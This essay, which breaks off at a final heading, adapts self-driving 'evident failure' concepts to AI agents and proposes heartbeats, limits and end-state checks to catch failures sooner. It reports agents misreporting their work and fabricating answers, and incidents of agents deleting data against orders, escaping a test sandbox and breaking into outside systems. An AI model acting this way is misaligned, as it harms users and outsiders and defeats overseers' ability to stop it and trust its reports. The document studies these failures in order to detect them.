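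The Law Commissions thought that requiring every self-driving car always to stop out of traffic might delay the technology too long and deprive people of its benefits. As a compromise, they accepted help from the user, but only after a warning that the user can hardly miss and with enough time to respond. If a tyre bursts, the car must still be able to detect the failure and keep itself under control until the user is ready.

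## Which AI agent failures reach a user who is not watching

A user absorbed in a film can still feel a tyre burst because it shakes the car they are sitting in. Someone who has asked an AI agent to sort several years of invoices may be working in another window or asleep, and the agent may be running on a distant server. They cannot physically feel the agent fail. The closest case in J3016 is the remote fallback-ready user, who perceives only what the vehicle transmits, but an agent may transmit nothing while it works.

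### What can reach someone doing something else

People often look away while an agent works. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, had 16 people build a web app or generate a video with an agent and logged what they did while waiting. With an ordinary agent interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35 per cent of their waiting time on other tabs. They answered messages, shopped for a gift and looked at lunch menus. A user who expects a run to last an hour has even more reason to leave.

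A failure can still reach such a person through something else they are dealing with:

- The result does not come. The user needs the sorted invoices for a meeting, and the folder is still empty.
- The computer slows down or locks, if the agent runs on it and uses up its memory.
- A bill arrives, or a notice that the account has reached its usage limit.
- A file that the user wants to open is missing.
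- Someone the agent contacted writes back, such as a customer asking why they received a reminder for an invoice they paid last year.

The usage notice comes closest to an alert, but it reports spending rather than failure, so a month of useful work could trigger it too.

How soon these signs appear also varies. A burst tyre pulls the car to one side at once, but a user may not notice that an agent has deleted an invoice until the next tax return.

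### A definition of an evident agent failure

J3016's idea of an evident failure needs some adjustment before it fits agents. The following definition has three conditions:

**An agent's failure is evident if it changes something the user attends to anyway, in time for the user to act, and the user can trace the change to the agent.**

The first condition adapts the term "normal duties" from airline engineers. Checking email, calendars and open documents usually counts as a normal duty, but reading the agent's activity log doesn't unless it is part of the user's work. Whether a failure meets the condition therefore depends on the user. An accountant who reconciles the books every evening would notice a lost invoice the same day, but a freelancer who looks at invoices once a year would not.

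Without the second condition, almost every agent failure would count as evident, because someone eventually looks for a missing file. "In time" means while the user can still prevent or undo most of the harm. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, the user has that long to notice, but if the agent bypasses the bin and there is no backup, noticing after the deletion is too late.

The third condition addresses the problem of blaming a failure on the wrong cause, as when a Level 3 user blames the thump on the road. A slow computer has many more likely causes than a faulty agent, such as a software update. A user who restarts the computer may accidentally stop the agent without learning that it had failed.

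A result that never comes is a hard case for this definition, because an absence is not a stimulus. The user notices it only if they expected the result by a certain time, and agents give them little basis for estimating that time. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 daily agent users, one of whom said that a run might end "within five seconds, or like an hour". This user often missed the end of a run even while watching for it.

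Suppose that a share *s* of runs stall, and that a share *R* of healthy runs are still going after a given time. If a run has produced nothing by then:

**Chance that it has stalled = s / (s + (1 − s) × R)**

If 2 per cent of runs stall, the chance that a run still going has stalled is only about 4 per cent when half of healthy runs have finished. It rises to 17 per cent when 10 per cent of healthy runs are still going, and to 67 per cent when 1 per cent are. How long it takes to reach those points depends on how widely run times vary. A third-party summary of a study by the AI company Anthropic, jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, puts the median turn of its coding agent Claude Code at 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1 per cent lasted more than 45 minutes. Because run times vary so much, a ten-minute silence could mean a stall or a hard task.

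### Eight failures compared

The table applies the definition to eight failures, assuming the agent sends no alert and the user is busy elsewhere. The entries are inferred from how such agents work, not measured.

| Failure | What the user may notice | In time to act? | Traceable to the agent? | Evident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No result | Usually, unless a deadline is close | Yes | Yes, once the user wants the result |
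| Stall | No result | Usually, unless a deadline is close | Yes, but it looks like slow work | Only after an unusually long wait |
| Endless loop | No result, slow computer, usage notice or bill | Perhaps with a usage notice, often not with a bill | Yes from an itemised bill, hardly from a slow computer | Sometimes |
| Expired login | No result, or a result with gaps | Usually, if the work stops | Yes, if the work stops | Not if the agent carries on without the data |
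| Mass deletion | Missing files | Only while a copy exists | Often, if the agent was using that folder | Only if the user soon needs the files |
| Action beyond the task | Reply from an outsider, or an unexpected change | Often too late to prevent it | Usually, if the reply quotes the agent's message | Sometimes |
| Plausible wrong answer | Nothing unusual | No | No | No |
| False report of success | A reassuring message | Only if the user soon relies on the result | Yes, once the result fails | Not from the report itself |

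The easiest failures to notice are the ones that stop the work, and these often cause only a delay. Failures that let the agent continue are harder to notice and can do more damage. In a car, dangerous failures are often easy to notice because a force that could throw the car off the road also shakes the people inside. File operations have no such physical effect on the user, so deleting 10,000 files can be as hard to notice as deleting one.

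If an agent stuck in an endless loop costs $6 an hour, a provider's notice at $50 would arrive after a little over eight hours. If the user relied on a monthly bill, the loop could cost $4,320 before they saw it. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) warns that silent failures in systems of several agents can quickly drive up computing costs, running time and the use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

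Software can easily recognise loops. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), which examines 1,000 runs by three coding agents, a simple check for repeated commands caught every task on which Google's Gemini never submitted an answer in five attempts. It raised no false alarms on the other two models. Tasks where an agent submitted a wrong answer all five times were more troublesome. The five wrong fixes closely resembled one another, which suggests that a user who reran the agent as a check could easily get the same mistake twice. But the study compared these fixes with fixes for different tasks, and even independent attempts at the same task would probably look more alike than those.

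### Faults in the tools and faults in the model

J3016's examples of evident failures concern the vehicle, not the ADS. In an agent, the AI model and the software that runs it correspond roughly to the ADS, and the tools, files, accounts and network connections the model uses correspond to the vehicle. An expired login or a broken search service is therefore closer to a broken suspension part. A wrong conclusion or a false report of success is more like an ADS steering smoothly towards the wrong lane, and J3016 does not make clear whether the user should notice that.

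The analogy is limited because a broken suspension part affects both the car and the user, while a broken tool usually affects only the agent. The tool's error message goes into the model's input. Even though the fault is outside the model, the user learns of it only if the agent reports it or if it also disrupts something the user is doing, as when a failed network connection interrupts their own work.

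Tool errors can be very common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes runs in which agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 models dealt with simulated airline and retail customers. Of the 654 tool responses, 44 per cent of those in the airline tasks and 72 per cent of those in the retail tasks contained words such as "error", "not found" or "denied". These models are several generations old, and "not found" can be a valid answer to a search. But the agent can at least see from such words that something may be wrong, whereas other tool failures give it no sign.

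*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measures these silent tool failures in 15 real APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from one another. Even when a monitor attached a warning to a suspect result, agents tended to give a number anyway, and 70.1 per cent of their answers were wrong. A short instruction allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2 per cent. The tool produced the faulty result, but the model turned it into a confident-looking answer. Many agents did mention the warning, which would help a user who read the whole reply.

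A personal-assistant system in continuous use since March 2026 has produced more extreme cases. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) sorts its silent failures into five classes:

- quirks of the environment or platform
- mismatched design assumptions
- errors that the software swallows or dilutes
- chains of fabrication by the model
- gaps in operation and record-keeping

In the fabrication class, the model turns an error into fluent, plausible text and delivers it to the user, a behaviour the paper calls "fail-plausible". The taxonomy comes from one system with about 40 scheduled jobs, so it may not suit every agent.

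When a search fails and an AI agent writes a plausible paragraph anyway, the paragraph hides the failure without supplying the missing information. An ADS that steers against a dragging brake also hides a fault, but its correction keeps the car in its lane for a while.

The evidence of a fault is often in the agent's own records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 72 per cent of failed runs, the record already contained evidence against the error before the failure. No agent acted on it in 88 per cent of those runs, so about 63 per cent of all failed runs contained evidence that the agents did not use. A user might have caught some of these errors by reading the record, but that would have required monitoring the agent.

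### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines failures in ordinary work, using 20,574 logged sessions from 1,639 software projects. An AI model identified episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed claims that the logs did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. One episode could show more than one kind of failure.

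| Failure | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38.33% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% |
| Faulty code | 17.82% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.56% |
| Going beyond the task | 10.20% |
| Malformed commands or tool calls | 2.87% |

Ordinary error messages expose malformed commands (the last row) most readily, and agents can often correct these without help. Most of the other failures involve what the model understood or how it reported its own work. Misreporting grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of misalignment fell.

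Every failure in this dataset reached a user, because Tang and colleagues counted only those that a developer had complained about. The shares therefore underrepresent failures that are hard to notice. The logs show the outcome of only 9.33 per cent of episodes. In 91.49 per cent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in only 2.99 per cent it corrected itself without prompting.

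Only 11 episodes caused system damage that was hard to reverse. In most of them, an agent did something the developer had not authorised, such as publishing a release without confirmation. Five of the 11 damaged something outside the project. A developer who learns of such an action from an outsider may be unable to undo it.

### How often agents report success falsely

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how common misreporting is from a random sample of real coding sessions rather than from complaints. They compared 435 of the agents' work reports with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37.24 per cent), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. Such a claim means that the user can't rely on the report alone, though it doesn't mean that the whole task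 failed.

A separate set contained 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3 per cent overstated the success of the task. Dealing with a challenged report took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time.

In one case, an agent falsely reported that it had repaired a database so that the necessary tables would exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors as before. This failure meets all three conditions because restarting the server was the natural next step, the developer could still fix the problem, and the link to the agent's repair was clear. If the developer had planned to restart the server a month later, the failure would have stayed hidden until then.

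*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents admit leaving work unfinished. It gave 12 models five review tasks, such as checking a set of mathematical proofs or the security of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's input limit. It counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

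By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9 per cent. In 409 of those runs the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not mention the unread files. Together, these two groups make up 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews and 54.6 per cent of all runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

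These tasks gave the agents many files to skip, so the rates may be higher than in everyday use. The researchers used records to determine which files the agents had read, but an AI model judged the wording of the final reports. The result is still worrying for the invoice user, because an agent that had opened only 300 of 400 invoices could deliver a tidy summary that looked complete.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines simulated customer service, where a database shows whether the agent changed a booking or issued a refund. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures, or 36 per cent, the agent claimed success in its last message. The share was 45 per cent for airline tasks and 47 per cent for retail tasks, but only 3 per cent for telecom tasks.

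A customer who receives a message that all is well needs a different figure, the share of such messages that are false. It can be estimated if every successful run also ended with a claim of success:

**Share of success messages that are false = false successes / (false successes + true successes)**

False successes made up about 11 per cent of apparent successes in the airline tasks (177 of 1,581), about 12 per cent in the retail tasks, and about 0.4 per cent in the telecom tasks (15 of 3,623).

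In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could independently check whether the problem was solved. A customer whose phone still has no signal is unlikely to let the agent close the case. Advani suggests that such checks may protect against false success, but notes that it would take more settings of this kind to show that they cause the difference. A phone that still doesn't work fits the definition of an evident failure because people pay attention to whether their own phone works, while they may not look for a refund until the next bank statement.

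Advani also examined older agents that carry out tasks in simulated personal apps for email, shopping and payments. In 1,879 failed runs, the agent recorded whether it had succeeded. It recorded success in 75.8 per cent of them. Because the sample contains only failures, this figure doesn't show how often a report of success is false.

Passing tests can also hide failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 runs (about 17 per cent) across seven agent systems. The tasks focused on security, where a program can do everything a user asks and still be easy to attack.

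### Whether people notice when they do look

The invoice user will eventually open the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what people notice at that stage. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the visible checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that those checks missed. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

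People easily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). For 34 of the 43 defects they left unfixed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, users did more than run the supplied checks, but often they only repeated an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, their tests produced evidence of the defect, but they did not recognise it. One defect was that the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero.

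The next table compares the measured rates. The studies count different things, so the percentages don't form a ranking.

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 real work reports | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37% |
| Smyth and colleagues | 1,140 file reviews | Unread files that the agent did not disclose | 55% |
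| Advani | 9,876 customer-service runs | Failure with a claim of success | 6% |
| *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* | 1,030 security-related runs | Confirmed silent failure | 17% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 71 silent defects | Defect that the user did not fix | 61% |

The people in the last row had the code in front of them and a reason to examine it. Someone who only glances at the result between other tasks would probably miss more.

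### How closely people watch agents

Few studies directly measure how much of a run people watch, so most of the evidence comes from interruptions and approvals. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which users interrupted coding agents in 5 per cent of interactions and objected to 41 per cent of the agents' outputs. People seem to object to finished work far more often than they interrupt work in progress. But a low interruption rate doesn't prove that nobody was watching, since a user may watch a run that needs no correction.

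People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to the jc-aiwiki summary, new users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may be responding when something catches their attention, which would be closer to receptivity than to monitoring. They may also give the agent harder tasks that go wrong more often.

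Requests for approval briefly bring the user back, but people may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* states that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic accepts that most of these requests probably concern safe, routine commands, and it had a reason to emphasise habitual approval, since it published the figure to explain why it was replacing most manual approval. With fewer requests, users also have fewer chances to notice that a run has gone wrong.

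Interviews suggest that users concentrate on what is easy to see. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants understood agents mainly through outputs, changes and logs, and were less sure what happened out of view. How closely they watched depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees reported not looking at much of what an agent was doing "unless it is not working". A user who checks only then would notice a crash but miss a wrong answer that looked plausible.

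A user who has not followed a run also knows less about what the agent has touched, which makes a later problem harder to trace. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people lose both the ability to engage with systems that rarely need them and their awareness of the situation. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of this over a much shorter time. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

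### What autonomy scales expect of the user

Several researchers have proposed levels of autonomy for agents, much as SAE International did for cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It treats autonomy as a design decision, so a developer could build the same capable agent to work at any of the five.

| Level | User's role | When the agent involves the user | How the user might learn of an unannounced failure |
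|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work throughout | By doing the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Often, as they share the work | By seeing the agent's progress |
| 3 | Consultant | When it needs preferences or expertise | When the agent consults them, or by looking at its findings |
| 4 | Approver | When it meets an obstacle or needs approval | Not specified |
| 5 | Observer | Never | By reading activity logs |

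Feng and colleagues describe a Level 2 user who sees the agent searching endlessly for papers or inventing references, and takes over. This user works alongside the agent and can see everything it does. A Level 4 user whose agent made the same mistakes might see nothing until the final report.

The Level 4 approver is closest to a fallback-ready user. The agent must contact this person when it needs a password, wants approval for an action with serious consequences, or hits a failure that stops it from continuing. These contacts correspond to requests to intervene. The scale doesn't include J3016's other expectation, that the user will respond to evident failures without a request. It also doesn't require the agent to report failures that don't stop it. In one example, a Level 4 agent ignores articles it can't access. That may be sensible for a broad survey, but the user might never learn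 that an important source was missing.

At Level 5, the user can read logs and use an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise influence the agent. Feng and colleagues leave open which monitoring tools would show a user when to press it. Without such tools, a user who isn't watching the logs may learn of a problem only after it has done damage.

They also propose testing agents with a "standby user", who helps only when the agent asks. Evaluators would begin with no help and add more in each round until the agent succeeded often enough. This would measure how much help an agent needs, but not whether a person busy with something else would notice a failure the agent did not report, because the standby user waits for requests.

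Feng and colleagues present their examples as descriptions rather than rules for developers, so it is understandable that they leave this duty out. The omission matters more when organisations use the levels to manage risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and cites J3016 as a precedent for scales that support regulation. It calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises, but describes the Level 5 user as able only to monitor. J3016 goes further by specifying who is expected to handle a failure at each level.

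Levels from different scales are also easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of definitions and measures, includes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role instead of the user's. At its Level 2, the AI is a consultant that acts only when a person calls on it, whereas at Feng and colleagues' Level 3, the user is the consultant and the agent leads the work. A customer who hears only that an agent works at the "consultant" level can't tell whether the user or the agent is supposed to lead.

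At Feng and colleagues' Level 4, the invoice agent would contact the user when an expired login stopped its work. Filing 200 invoices under the wrong year would not stop its work, so it would have no obstacle to report, and the scale does not cover who should notice the error.

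## How agent failures were noticed, and signals that reveal them sooner

A user whose agent filed 200 invoices under the wrong year might not find out until the next tax return. People rarely publish accounts of such small failures, but users and developers have described several larger ones. Their accounts give some idea of who notices a failure, how, and after how long.

### Users who lost their data

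In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online service for creating software. The project was under a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), it deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission.

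Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July. He had been working with the agent for nine days, according to an article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. His app depended on the database, so the loss affected something he was already working on. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) also mentions faked data, which is much harder to notice than an empty database.

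The agent told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. The Stack reports that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's instructions describe a rollback that also reverses database changes. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin eventually tried the rollback and got his data back. He had noticed the deletion in time to act, but the agent's answer could easily have persuaded him that it was too late.

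In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, noticed a failure while it was still happening. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her home computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it began deleting them. She ordered it to stop twice, in different words, according to Tom's Hardware. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. By the time she shut down its processes by hand, it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

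Yue was like a remote fallback-ready user whose controls do not work. An earlier alert would have saved some emails, but a stop button that worked from her phone would have saved more.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Even with security staff and monitoring tools, developers can miss or misjudge a failure. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were meant to solve cybersecurity exercises inside an isolated network, but they got out and searched for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates on which its staff and tools noticed something.

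The first signs came weeks earlier, around 26 May, when an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a makeshift message board. On 26 June, agents took over a server that supplied software to the test network, and a security tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the right test and found that agents were using the server as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

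The agents then used the server so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. The outage triggered another alert, and on 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents had found another way onto the internet by 8 July.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, which agents were attacking separately. Staff investigating the alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating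 the same incident. Without the attack on its own systems, OpenAI would not have received that alert and might have taken longer to make the connection.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. These problems need different remedies. A more sensitive detector would not have helped on 27 June, when staff had a correct alert within about a day and decided to let the run continue.

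### The Medicare portal

The agent that entered an Australian government portal in June 2026 was working on an ordinary research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It was supposed to use published statistics but got into non-public files on the portal, which provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

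Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The documents put the break-in at between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, until the agency's daily check. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

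OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the company's response. OpenAI found the break-in only because it had begun reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. The Australian government had not noticed it either, and its investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

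Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June. OpenAI took up to 55 of those days to find the break-in and at least 29 to report it, so faster detection alone would still have left the agency waiting for weeks. The genuine warning then went to an inbox that the minister responsible said was prone to hoaxes.

The first warning was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later statement, as IT-Online reports it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI reported no access to patients' records in either message.

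A researcher who asked this question would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the failure was in how the agent looked for the answer. The answer itself might even have been correct, since the portal held real statistics.

### Outsiders who noticed first

Sometimes the first person to notice a failure has no connection with the agent. On 2 June 2026, a volunteer moderator of a German programming wiki saw what looked like spam. It came from OpenAI's agents, which were using the wiki to exchange messages. According to Business Today (2026), the moderator spent evening after evening deleting pages by hand. At one point, the agents were creating about 400 pages a day and the moderator was deleting about 100.

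The moderator had noticed the failure but could not trace its source. Some OpenAI employees had known about the incident for weeks, but the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it in September (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI later said it had not considered the activity a security incident.

Outside researchers then traced the activity to at least 12 more websites, Fortune (2026) reports. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times, but someone had to look at the statistics to notice. External testing partners also found two other incidents in which models went beyond the limits of a test, according to OpenAI (2026).

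On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for disclosing misaligned model behaviour and included six reports. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives dates for two of them. In one, an internal model looking for revenue data used access keys that other people had accidentally made public. When it could not get the data, it made up the figures and attributed them to the requested website. OpenAI found out ten days later. In the other, a model added stray instructions to its own working summaries, which OpenAI found after 22 days.

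The table compares the delays.

| Failure | Who noticed first | What drew their attention | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | User | Trouble in the project he was working on | Exact time unclear |
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | User | Emails disappearing | Noticed during the deletion |
| Revenue data, May 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear | 10 days |
| German wiki, spring 2026 | Volunteer moderator | Apparent spam | Start unclear, public link to OpenAI about three months after the first spam |
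| OpenAI's software server, June 2026 | OpenAI | Security alert | 1 day, but 9 days until staff found administrator control |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | Review of old runs | Up to 55 days, and 84 until it told the agency |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Its own investigation | At most 5 days, and 9 until OpenAI made the link |
| Stray instructions, July 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear | 22 days |

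These cases overrepresent failures that somebody noticed. Suppose agents cause 100 obvious failures and 1,000 quiet ones, and 90 per cent of the obvious failures and 5 per cent of the quiet ones become public. The public record would contain 90 obvious failures and 50 quiet ones. Obvious failures would make up about 64 per cent of reported failures, compared with about 9 per cent of all failures.

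The table probably also understates the delays, because a failure from June 2026 that takes a year to discover cannot appear in it yet. OpenAI warned that its six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The cases are also better evidence about OpenAI than about other developers, although The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months late.

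### Heartbeats

A developer can build in signals that alert the user to a quiet failure, so the user no longer has to notice it through its effects. The next table shows how three such signals would deal with five failures. It is based on how the signals work, not on trials.

| Failure | Heartbeat | Limit on time, money or actions | Check of the end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Reveals it quickly | Reveals it when the time runs out | Reveals it when the check runs |
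| Endless loop | Misses it unless the signal reports progress | Reveals it | Reveals it if the check runs on a schedule |
| Mass deletion | Misses it | Stops it if the limit counts deleted items | Reveals it |
| Invoices under the wrong year | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it only if the check compares dates |
| Break-in at another website | Misses it | May stop it after repeated refusals | Misses it if the answer looks right |

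A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A monitor raises an alert when a heartbeat fails to arrive, so it can detect failures that prevent the program from sending an error message, such as a loss of power.

If an agent sends a heartbeat every T seconds and crashes at a random moment, the next heartbeat is due T/2 seconds later on average. With a heartbeat every minute, the monitor therefore detects a crash after about 30 seconds, plus any time allowed for late messages.

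Messages sometimes get lost, so a cautious monitor waits until it has missed several in a row. If it waits for *k* missed heartbeats:

**Average delay = (k − ½) × T**

If an agent sends a heartbeat every minute, waiting for three misses in a row instead of one raises the average delay in detecting a failure from 30 seconds to two and a half minutes. It also reduces false alarms. If 1 per cent of heartbeats are lost at random, a monitor that reacts to a single miss would raise nearly five false alarms in an eight-hour run, while one that waits for three would raise one in about 2,100 runs. Real networks often lose several messages together, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

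If a separate program sends the heartbeat, the signal may continue while the agent itself is stuck. Developers can avoid this by having the agent's software send a heartbeat only after it finishes a piece of work, such as an invoice, so that the heartbeats stop when the agent stalls. This would not reveal an agent that files invoices under the wrong year, because it would still send a heartbeat after each one.

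OpenAI's agents were very active throughout the Hugging Face break-in, so a heartbeat would have suggested that all was well.

### Limits on time, money and actions

A time limit stops a run that has lasted too long, or alerts the user. The limit is hard to choose because healthy runs vary so much in length. Going by the Claude Code figures above, a limit of 45 minutes would interrupt only one turn in 1,000. But if an agent stalled after a minute, the user would wait another 44 minutes to find out. A limit on the time since the last finished invoice would reveal the stall sooner.

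A spending limit works the same way for an endless loop. If the loop costs $6 an hour, a hard limit of $12 stops it after two hours. An agent can do a lot of damage for less than $12, though, so a limit on what it may change is often more useful.

If OpenClaw had needed fresh approval after every 20 deletions, Yue would have lost at most 20 emails before the agent had to stop. A limit on the number of records affected would have protected Lemkin, but a limit of 20 commands would not have, because an agent may be able to delete a whole database with one command.

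The agent also must not be able to ignore the limit. Yue had told OpenClaw to wait for her approval, and Lemkin's project was under a freeze, but neither instruction stopped the agent. A program outside the agent can block the deletion even if the agent disobeys, unless the agent finds a way around the program, as OpenAI's agents did with their network controls.

Some limits can reveal behaviour outside the user's own files. The thousands of requests for one university page would have exceeded almost any sensible limit on repeated requests. The agent in the Medicare case met several blocks before it got in, according to the Australian prime minister, and a monitor could have stopped it after, say, five refusals. But refusals also occur in ordinary work. Error messages of all kinds were so common in the simulated airline and retail tasks described earlier that a limit of five would have interrupted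 many harmless runs, unless the monitor could distinguish refused access from a failed search.

### Checking the end state

An end-state check compares what the agent left with what should be there. For the invoice user, a small program could count the files before and after the run, confirm that every invoice appears exactly once, and compare the total amounts. This would reveal a deleted invoice or an agent that opened only 300 of the 400 files and reported success.

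Such a check must not rely on the agent's account. The agent told Lemkin he couldn't recover the database, but the rollback worked when he tried it. A second AI model is not a fully independent check, because it may make the same mistake as the first. Counting files is less flexible than asking a second model, but much harder to get wrong.

A count would not reveal that 200 invoices are in the folder for the wrong year. To find that error, the program has to compare the date on each invoice with the name of the folder, or the user has to look at a few invoices. Checking a small random sample usually reveals a systematic error but usually misses a rare one. If half of the 400 invoices are misfiled, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them 99.9 per cent of the time. If only four are misfiled, a sample of ten will include one less than 10 per cent of the time, and the user would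 have to look at more than half of the invoices to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

An end-state check also covers only the places its author thought to look. Checking the answer to the Medicare question would not have revealed the break-in. Someone would have had to examine which websites the agent visited and what it did there. Those records exist for many agents, but reading them is monitoring, which a fallback-ready user is not expected to do, so a program has to read them.

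### Stopping when a signal is missing

An alert is useful only if somebody responds. If the user ignores a request to intervene, the car's last safeguard is to stop in its lane. An agent can have a similar safeguard if it may continue only while it keeps receiving permission.

Suppose a monitor renews the agent's permission every two minutes, and a program outside the agent blocks all changes when the permission expires. If the monitor crashes or the connection fails, the agent stops within two minutes, and after one minute on average. An agent deleting ten emails a minute could delete at most 20 more. In Yue's case, a system that needed regular renewal from her phone would have stopped when she didn't renew it. Instead, she had to send a stop command, which the agent disregarded.

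This protects against a missing signal but not a wrong one. A monitor that detects nothing unusual would keep renewing the permission while the agent misfiled invoices, and so would a user who approves every request out of habit.

Stopping can also do harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving files may leave two incomplete folders, and one that halts during a batch of payments may leave it unclear who has been paid. The agent therefore needs an equivalent of the minimal risk condition, a state in which it can safely wait. For the invoices, the agent could work on a copy and replace the original folder only at the end.

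The same principle can apply to alerts. On 27 June, OpenAI staff needed a reason to stop the run and did not think they had one. If every such alert had paused the run automatically, they would have needed a reason to restart it. Automatic pauses might have kept the server from failing a week later, but they would not necessarily have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI did stop its cybersecurity tests in early July, and the agents found a different way out within about a day of the restart.

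### How many alerts are real

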